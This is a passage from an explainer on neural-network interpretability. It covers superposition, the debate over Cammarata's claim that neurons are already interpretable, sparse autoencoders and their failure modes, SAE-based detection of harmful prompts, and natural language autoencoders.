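The network could instead represent two features, each on its own axis, and ignore the other three. If each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and all are equally important, this arrangement has an average loss of 3p(1 − p), because the best output for an ignored feature is its average, p. At p = 0.01 the loss is about 0.030, compared with 0.006 for the pentagon. At p = 0.3 it is 0.63, compared with 0.69 for the pentagon. Superposition therefore gives a lower loss when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. Most things a language model represents are sparse; the Eiffel Tower, for example, is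 absent from nearly all text.

Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models arranged features in pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, and that the change to superposition was abrupt, like a phase change. They warned that it was very unclear how far these results carried over to real networks.

### Storing features and computing with them

The toy model only stores features and reads them back. An MLP layer also has to compute new features, such as whether a text is both about France and in the past tense. It could give this combination its own neuron, or it could spread the computation over many neurons that each take part in other computations too. In the second case, later layers would read the result from the overall pattern of activity. Elhage and colleagues showed that at least some kinds of computation can work this second way, but they did not show that trained language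 models do it.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, and gives four reasons.

The first is noise. A misreading like the one in the pentagon is tolerable if the next step filters it out, but Linsefors expects too much interference if superposition is everywhere. The second is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. GPT-3 has four neurons per stream dimension in each of its 96 layers, so 384 neurons share every dimension of the stream.

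The network could in principle correct the errors, but Linsefors thinks the loss would probably outweigh the gain, since neurons used to reduce noise are not available for other computation. The last reason is that decomposing a network's weights revealed fewer active components in the MLP layers than neurons, whereas computing in superposition should produce more components than neurons. The decomposition method may have missed some components, which would weaken this evidence.

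Linsefors restricts the claim to well-trained networks at or near full capacity. A network with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything, so finding no superposition in it would prove little.

Other researchers still assume the opposite. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe each neuron as contributing to several features, in ways that depend on the context. They add that even if every neuron carried a single concept, neurons in different layers would still communicate through the crowded residual stream, which creates useless or harmful connections called *interference weights*. In the pentagon, for example, WᵀW links feature 1 to its neighbours with a weight of 0.309, although nothing in the task relates them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the links between features went unused over millions of tokens, because the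 two features were never active together. A researcher who reads only the weights could easily mistake such a link for part of a circuit.

### Cammarata's challenge

Nick Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and found its car-and-dog circuit with Chris Olah in 2019. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they both misread the circuit. Cammarata presents the long essay as a working hypothesis. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) dates the essay to 15 October 2026.

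Under the new interpretation, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, explains how the mistake arose. Researchers used to study a neuron by generating an image that activated it as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training photographs include many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in these images whatever the neuron detected. Cammarata's group kept the procedure close to activations that real photographs produce. They also looked at what lowered the neuron's activation. Pointed fox faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat raised it, while balls, wheels and round faces lowered it.

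The dog neurons turned out to detect whether an object faces the camera and looks symmetrical. A car seen from the front fits that description, and the signal continues to later circuits for cars and for dogs. For the circuit to be an example of superposition, some later neuron would have to recover "car" from the combination of dog neurons. Cammarata found no such neuron, and knows of no other published circuit that would serve as an example.

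Retraining provides broader evidence than the two corrected examples. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost no neurons in its last layer, which Cammarata attributes to the architecture. With newer design improvements, but the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

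In another experiment, Cammarata cut a layer of 480 neurons down to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. 雷峰网 reports that one neuron then covered curves that had previously taken ten detectors for different angles, and two others covered circles. This seems to count against the idea that a shortage of neurons leads to superposition, which predicts that the ten would respond to mixtures of unrelated things. The result is not decisive, because curves and circles appear in most photographs. The pentagon calculation shows that superposition is not worthwhile for common features, so rare features would be a harder test.

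Cammarata proposes *recursive generalization* as a replacement for superposition. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern and extends to neighbouring ones during training, as a branch grows smaller branches. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. An image neuron first detected rapeseed flowers, then extended to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

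The two theories make different predictions about training. Superposition allows almost any two features to share a neuron if they rarely occur together, while recursive generalization requires a path of related steps. With enough effort, a researcher can find a path between almost any two things, so recording the stages as they occur, as Cammarata did for "iy", is much better evidence than reconstructing them afterwards. Even if researchers know how a neuron developed, later neurons still need other information to distinguish rapeseed from broccoli when that neuron is active.

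### Two poles in one neuron

For language models, Cammarata counts the *poles* of neurons, because most current models use a gated neuron called SwiGLU. It reads its input x along two directions and multiplies the results:

a = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x)

SiLU(z) is z divided by 1 + e⁻ᶻ. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor works like a gate. If the gate reading is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when the other reading is 2 and about −5.7 when it is −2. If the gate reading is −3, the activation is within 0.3 of zero in both cases.

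The neuron adds a times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so a negative activation subtracts that vector. The two signs are the neuron's two poles. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show that the poles also respond to different inputs. When the gate is wide open, the activation is roughly the product of the two readings, g and u, and

gu = ¼[(u + g)² − (u − g)²]

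The positive pole therefore depends mainly on the sum of w_gate and w_up, and the negative pole on their difference. In trained models, w_gate and w_up are nearly perpendicular, and so are their sum and difference. The two poles can thus respond to unrelated things, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat every neuron as two features.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A neuron can have a different job at each pole, so the estimate does not mean that 90% of neurons carry a single concept.

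The contrast with 2023 is still large. That year, Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a one-layer language model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But the models, the tools and the standard of success have all changed since then, and the three figures do not show how much each change contributed to the difference.

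Cammarata says the 90% figure also changes with the cutoff for weak activations, the layer, and choices about what counts as one job, such as whether to count similar idioms in two languages as one thing. Qwen3-32B has a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. When an automated tool reported unrelated jobs for this neuron, it had often missed that the neuron was predicting the word "boat", because the tool looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata kept the overall figure mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

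Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the effect of the cutoff by testing how easily one can tell passages that activate a neuron from other passages. They first used only the strongest activations, then sampled from the whole range. On the strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as the learned features of a *transcoder*, a second network that imitates an MLP layer. Over the whole range, the neurons' scores dropped noticeably more than the transcoder features' scores. The broader activations formed several clusters, each coherent by itself.

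*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that ordinary training always produces neurons that each carry a single concept. It trained a model that keeps only its strongest neuron activations. GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, described 100 neurons from the passages that activated them most strongly, then used each description to sort ten active passages from ten silent ones. It was right 86.6% of the time for this model, a 43% improvement over a comparable ordinary model, which must therefore have scored about 61%. Guessing would give 50%. A better judge might have scored higher on the ordinary model's neurons, but descriptions of their strongest activations did not transfer well to their other activations.

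### Testing the strong activations

Ignoring weak activations is reasonable if they hardly affect the output. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this condition on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, in every layer and at every token, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. From a starting loss of 2, that would be a rise of 0.058, which would lower the typical probability of the correct next token by about 6%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This supports Cammarata's focus on strong activations. But an average over ordinary text can hide a large effect on rare behaviour, so the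 weak activations may still matter in some cases.

Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's activations by computation and called each group a *mode*. Passages about different subjects share a mode if the same earlier neurons activate the neuron and the same later neurons use its output. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For example, a neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

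Any procedure that sorts examples into groups could make an arbitrary direction look orderly, so the analysis includes random directions as baselines. If their modes were as few and as clear as those of neurons, the result would reflect the sorting more than the neurons. The analysis would show that a neuron's own axis is a good unit only if neurons did better than random directions.

Finally, AI agents studied the neurons and wrote a short description of each, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

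- Given a description, a judge model predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternatives were random passages. This is a fairly easy test. A description that says only "Colorado" separates a text about Denver from a recipe, but it might do much worse on a text about Utah.

- In a stricter test, the judge estimated the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers put these estimates into the model in place of the real values. In the range of strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that could be repaired.

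- The agents also wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that merely summarised familiar examples would be unlikely to achieve this.

These tests concern what activates a neuron, whereas Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream. They used the J-lens to read these vectors and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is clearly polysemantic, and an automated description of those inputs does not mention the name "John", but the vector it adds corresponds to "John" in both cases.

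In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This result describes individual activations, so it doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning. A neuron could contribute one concept with its positive pole and another with its negative pole without adding both at once. The result also relies on the J-lens, which can miss concepts that have no one-token name.

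Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This answers an older objection that each layer might represent information differently. A third objection was that facts are spread over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but these neurons mostly represented related concepts. This may also explain how a model without superposition can know more facts than it has neurons, since many facts can combine the same concepts in different ways.

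### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models and the other 17 were *dense*, meaning that every neuron is available for every token. The study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep.

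Larger models needed a smaller share. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Every dense family showed a rise:

| Family | Growth in model size | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
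| Gemma 3 | 100 times | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 23 times | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 7 times | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 4 times | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

All 286,000 neurons could have clear meanings, so these counts don't show that the neurons are hard to interpret, despite the post's title. But even clear meanings would leave a great deal to explain. At one second per neuron, reading the list for a single token would take about 79 hours. A particular answer may depend on far fewer neurons. For example, Arora and colleagues found that about 100 control whether a verb agrees with its subject.

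inneratom-ai also found that the original figure of 7.8% leaves out one part of the model. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a *shared expert* that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. With its neurons included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If all the active neurons compete on equal terms, the model needs 12% to stay within the same loss.

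Neurons in experts look unusually selective, with their strongest activations on only a few distinct tokens, but this could be because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the same tokens, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used. That model's router depends much less on which token it receives, so the result may not hold there.

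### The public dispute

Cammarata's essay attracted unusual attention for work on interpretability. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports praise from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and from an OpenAI researcher who called the essay a "major moment in scientific history". Other specialists were much less impressed, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of their comments to *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

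Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' internal workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%, and thought the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because Cammarata's is the share of neuron poles with a job that someone can name, while Hilton's is the share of the whole computation that someone can explain.

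Potts and the others commented three weeks before the paper by Tigges and colleagues appeared. The paper's measurements give enough support to the claim that many neurons have describable functions that "hunch" is too harsh a word for it. They are much weaker evidence against the complaint that the underlying problems remain as hard as before. Cammarata accepts that the findings are not a full solution and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

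### What legible neurons would explain

Neurons with known meanings have already been useful for some practical tasks, none of which required training a second network. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training, and they worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour.

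Explaining a computation is harder, as arithmetic shows. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that found small sets of neurons carrying out arithmetic by rules of thumb, such as detecting that a number lies in a certain range. A neuron that is active when the first number is between 30 and 39 has a clear meaning, but in "36 + 59" it only narrows the answer to between 89 and 98. An explanation of how the model reaches 95 has to describe how this neuron combines with others, include the attention heads that bring the two numbers together, and distinguish the connections that matter from interference weights.

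The descriptions may also fail on unusual inputs, where an explanation would be most valuable. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that the results of Tigges and colleagues depend on which texts they used. The post suggests trying gibberish, patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself, and prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It also proposes that an explanation of the model's behaviour should be more informative than reading the prompt.

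Finally, some concepts seem to have no neuron of their own, at least in dense models. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons that represent particular two-word phrases, using 1,500 phrases from web text. For a typical phrase, some neuron could separate text containing it from other text almost perfectly, but the passage that activated that neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase. With transcoder features, the top passage contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases. The rate for neurons in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, was 20.1%, possibly higher than in dense models because mixture-of-experts models have many more neurons available to represent rare things.

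## Sparse dictionaries and what they miss

A phrase that has no neuron of its own may still have a direction across many neurons. A probe can find that direction, but only after someone has chosen the concept and labelled examples of it. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that learns candidate directions without labels. Researchers train it on many activations from one place in a model, and it rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the activation has numbers, because superposition would allow a model to store that many features.

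### One activation, two dictionary entries

The first half of an SAE, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into a list of strengths z, one for each dictionary entry. The second half, the decoder, turns the strengths back into an approximate activation x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one entry. The vector b is a fixed offset, and b_enc works as a set of thresholds, one per entry. After ReLU, most of z is zero, which makes it a *sparse code*. Training minimises

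L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the strengths. Researchers would rather penalise the number of active entries, but that number changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. They penalise the sum of the strengths instead. All directions have length 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

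Take an activation with three numbers, x = (2.6, 0.8, 0.1), a dictionary of four entries, and b = 0:

| Entry | Direction | Encoder's reading | Strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 2 |
| Landmark | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.0 | 1 |
| Japan | (−1, 0, 0) | −2.0 | 0 |
| Past tense | (0, 0, 1) | −0.1 | 0 |

The encoder's weights for "France" are (1, −0.75, 0), so its reading is 2.6 − 0.6 = 2. The negative weight removes what "landmark" contributes to the first coordinate. The reading for "past tense" is 0.1 minus a threshold of 0.2. The SAE has now split the activation into two entries and an error:

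(2.6, 0.8, 0.1) = 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 0.1)

With λ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.61. Turning on "past tense" at a strength of 0.1 would remove the error of 0.01 but add 0.02 to the penalty, so the entry stays off. With λ = 0.05, turning it on would add only 0.005, so the entry would turn on. The researcher's choice of λ therefore affects whether the tense shows up in the code. The names in the table are for convenience. Real entries have only numbers, and someone has to work out their meanings afterwards.

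The penalty also makes the SAE's readings slightly too low. If "France" alone is present with a true strength of 2, (2 − t)² + 0.2t is lowest at t = 1.9, so the SAE gives a reading of 1.9. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero. TopK avoids this shrinkage and lets the researcher set the number of active entries directly.

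### From 512 neurons to millions of features

The first detailed demonstration came from Anthropic. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features most closely. (Researchers usually call the entries "features", although whether an entry is a feature of the model is part of what they have to establish.)

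One entry responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the entry was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron did anything similar, and the most closely correlated one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the entry's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. This was an independent check, because the SAE was trained only on the activations, not on the model's output. A dictionary for a second transformer, trained from a different random start, contained an entry whose activity had a 0.91 correlation with that of the original entry.

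Bricken and colleagues had picked that entry because it was easy to test. To judge typical entries, one of them rated 162 features and neurons from examples across the whole range of activation, without knowing which were which. On the 14-point scale, the median feature scored 12 and the median neuron 0. Features also had a clear but smaller advantage when Anthropic's Claude used written descriptions to predict which tokens each feature or neuron made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance.

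Seven months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. Its three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, with fewer than 300 active per token on average. Some entries were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the SAE's training data contained only text. Others responded to both insecure code and discussions of it.

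They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features against its proposed meaning. The strongest activations all fit, but the bridge feature also activated more weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions. In the largest dictionary, 65% of entries were inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced this share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains inactive entries to reconstruct the error the others leave.

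### What the reconstruction loses

Templeton and colleagues' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The rest could still be important, since a small share of the variance can have most of the effect, as it did in the J-space experiments. A more direct test is to replace x with x̂ in the model and measure the loss on ordinary text.

Researchers used to compare the result with setting the whole activation to zero. On this scale, Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary recovered 79% of what the MLP layer contributes, and one with 131,072 entries recovered 94.5%. But zeroing the residual stream of a large model is so destructive that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues therefore proposed *pretraining compute recovered*, a measure based on how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as the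 model with the reconstruction in place.

"Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" tested a 16-million-entry dictionary by replacing the activations of a single GPT-4 layer with the dictionary's reconstruction of them. The dictionary scored 98.2% on the older measure, which compares the resulting loss with the loss when the activations are set to zero. On the paper's new measure, which converts loss into training compute, GPT-4 with the replaced layer was only as good as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

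A hypothetical example shows how both figures can be right. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2, and zeroing the layer raises it to 12. Recovering 98.2% of the difference leaves a loss of 2.18, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 16%. Since loss falls very slowly as training runs grow, reducing it from 2.18 to 2 may have taken nine-tenths of the compute. That reduction probably also reflects much of what distinguishes a strong model from a weaker one, which is what most needs explaining.

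As Gao and colleagues added entries to the dictionary, the reconstruction error and the damage to the model's predictions both fell steadily. But larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and the fitted trend matched the data much better when it included some error that would remain however many entries were added. Gao and colleagues suggest that some activations may contain structure of another kind, or noise.

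*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) keeps the SAE fixed and makes a small adjustment to the language model's weights so that the model works better with reconstructed activations. But the dictionary then describes the adjusted model, which is a problem for anyone who wanted to understand the original.

### Features that split and features with holes

Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary, with 512 entries, had one entry for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 entries had three. One responded mostly to letters, another mostly to digits, and the third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that the strings it responded to decoded into readable text. The dictionary with 16,384 entries had many more. This division of one entry into several as the dictionary grows is called *feature splitting*. One of the larger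 dictionaries had over a hundred entries for the word "the" in different contexts.

The finer entries reflect real patterns. The digit entry, for instance, makes another digit less likely to come next, which is correct because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of fine-grained features and that a small dictionary gives a useful summary of it, in which case the dictionary's exact size doesn't matter much.

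But the training objective doesn't determine where splitting should stop. Gao and colleagues note that a dictionary of unlimited size could give every possible activation its own entry and so reconstruct everything perfectly with one active entry at a time. This dictionary would have an ideal score but explain nothing. The number of features therefore depends mostly on the dictionary, so "millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet" is not a count of the model's concepts.

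*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Suppose every mention of the Eiffel Tower also involves France. If France has the direction (1, 0) and the tower's own details have the direction (0, 1), a text about the tower gives the activation (1, 1).

| Dictionary | Code for a text about the tower | Active entries | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 0 and 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

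Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly, apart from rounding, and both represent other texts about France with the first entry alone. Training favors the second dictionary because its code is sparser. Its first entry still looks like a France feature on almost every text, but it is inactive on the Eiffel Tower sentence because the tower's entry also represents France there. A researcher who removed the France entry to test whether the model relies on "France" in that sentence would see no change and wrongly conclude that it doesn't. The same error would be more serious with an entry for deception, for example.

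*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured splitting and absorption in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, using features for a word's first letter. It trained probes that could use only a fixed number of dictionary entries. Allowing a second entry sharply improved the probe's score for words beginning with L, so that concept had split, but made little difference for N. Splitting was more frequent in sparser dictionaries. Absorption was more frequent in wider and sparser ones, so enlarging a dictionary to reduce its reconstruction error makes absorption worse.

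Matryoshka SAEs, from 2025, are the most promising fix for absorption. Their nested dictionaries are trained together, so the first few entries also have to reconstruct activations without the later ones. If a small dictionary has no entry for the Eiffel Tower, its France entry has to activate on the tower too, or the reconstruction gets worse. In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind credit the design with substantial progress on absorption.

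### Curved features and random starts

An SAE gives each entry one direction, but days of the week lie on a circle and other features on more complicated curves. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how SAEs represent such shapes. The tidier possibility is that a small, fixed group of entries together spans the space containing the curve. Alternatively, each entry could cover one stretch of the curve.

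Researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of five designs, including TopK and Matryoshka, on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. With every design, reconstructing a curve took many more dictionary entries than the curve has dimensions, and the entries covered overlapping stretches of it with considerable redundancy. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some entries that became active every ten years, marking the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. The code as a whole preserves the curve's shape, but the shape can't be recognised from any single entry.

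Bhalla and colleagues use this to defend SAEs against several earlier complaints. One is that retraining an SAE from a different random start, or *seed*, gives a different dictionary. Suppose a feature is spread evenly around a circle and six dictionary entries have to cover it. Six directions 60° apart work, and turning all six by 10° or 25° gives the same average error and penalty. The random start determines which of these equally valid sets the SAE learns.

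The other complaint is that pushing an activation along one entry's direction often fails to change the model's behaviour cleanly. If the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, adding Tuesday's direction to Monday's position gives a point only halfway round to Tuesday and 1.8 times as far from the centre as any day. The later layers then receive an activation unlike any they normally get.

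This explains concepts such as dates and temperatures well, but it is less clear how much of the instability comes from curves. Bricken and colleagues found closely matching features for Arabic, Hebrew, DNA and base64 in two separately trained transformers, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.92, but they had chosen those features for being crisp. Absorption can happen without a curve, as the France example shows. If many dictionaries are equally valid, a researcher still can't treat an entry in one of them as a part of the model.

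To address this, Bhalla and colleagues look for groups of entries. For every pair, they estimate how much more or less likely one entry is to be active when the other is, after accounting for the rest of the dictionary. A negative link can also indicate a group, because two neighbouring tiles may rarely be active together. This method recovered the groups for colours, temperature and political bias without labels, and also found one for the uncertainty of scientific measurements. Comparing the entries' directions, a common earlier approach, did not separate the groups. But Bhalla and colleagues call their procedure "a workaround, not a solution", and many entries belong to more than one group.

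### Scores that can mislead

An SAE will find structure in any activations that have some, including those of a network that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of their transformer and trained a dictionary on the resulting activations. Many of its entries responded to exactly one token, such as "file" or "nature". These entries are easy to describe, but they exist because even random weights turn different tokens into different activations, so the dictionary can recover the input even when the transformer is untrained.

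The shuffled network's remaining entries responded to odd subsets of things like computer code, and the researchers could not make sense of them. They concluded that training had added real structure. But their comparison relied on people looking at the entries. A test that only measures whether a description predicts when an entry is active would give the "file" entry a perfect score in either network, so a good average score on such a test is weak evidence about what a model has learned. An entry's effects on the output are more informative, since a shuffled network makes no sensible predictions for an entry to support.

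Descriptions can also score well while being too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" covers every case where the feature is active and many where it isn't, but it still scored highly under a widely used method.

Averaging interpretability scores equally over all dictionary entries can also mislead. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which most entries each detect one rare pair of words, while a few incomprehensible entries do all the reconstruction. The average score would be high even though nearly everything in the code would be uninterpretable. They recommend weighting each entry by how often it is active. They also changed the training penalty so that it fell much more heavily on entries active on more than about a tenth of all tokens. This removed most of those entries and made reconstruction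 slightly worse, while the weighted interpretability scores stayed level or improved slightly.

### Harmful prompts and a plain linear probe

None of this would matter much if SAEs were clearly useful, so Smith and colleagues tested them on the practical task of detecting harmful requests, including those that contain a *jailbreak*, text designed to get around a model's safety training. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts because a classifier built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than a linear probe that uses the whole activation.

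Training used 4,046 prompts and activations from Gemma 2 9B. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including jailbreaks that had not appeared in training and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

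The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single SAE entry could not fit the training prompts. Probes that used about 20 entries could, but they did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

The SAE's reconstructions were missing some of the information. A linear probe trained on them scored only about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 lower after the extra training. This loss would barely have shown up in the standard measures of reconstruction.

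*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 paper that covered many more datasets, reached a similar result. SAE probes occasionally did better, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers say they were repeatedly misled by promising early results that disappeared when compared with a strong enough alternative. They also suspect that better reconstruction, the usual goal of new SAE designs, doesn't lead to better performance on tasks people care about.

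The comparison arguably favours probes, because a probe is trained on labelled examples of the concept, while an SAE must already have found the concept in training that didn't target it. "Harmful intent" may also be a mixture of many things that the model doesn't represent as one concept. Smith and colleagues consider this possible and say they are no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should outperform a probe.

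The case for SAEs is stronger in discovery, where nobody knows what to label. In the same project, one of the entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar accidental differences from the data, so the SAE deserves some credit for the linear probe's excellent score. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found comparable dataset flaws using simpler tools, which weakens this case for SAEs but does not refute it.

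Smith's group moved its effort away from basic SAE research. It kept SAEs as one tool among others but said the field had probably invested too much in them.

### Activations described in sentences

A dictionary entry is hard to use partly because someone must first work out what it means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the sparse code with ordinary English. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives one activation h and writes a few short paragraphs, z. The *reconstructor* receives only those paragraphs and produces an activation. Training reduces the average of

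|h − AR(z)|²

where AR is the reconstructor.

An unmodified copy of the model produces nonsense when it receives a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began by giving Claude Opus 4.5 pieces of text and asking it to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained both parts of the NLA on these descriptions paired with the real activations. After this training, the NLA explained 30–40% of the variance.

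The verbalizer was then trained by reinforcement learning. It sampled descriptions and received a higher reward when the reconstructor's output was closer to the original activation, while the reconstructor was trained on the same pairs of descriptions and activations by gradient descent. A penalty discouraged the verbalizer from producing gibberish that only the reconstructor could decode. After training, the NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly reduced this, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

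The method has already helped researchers debug a model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Long before the model switched languages, the descriptions repeatedly included the claim that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

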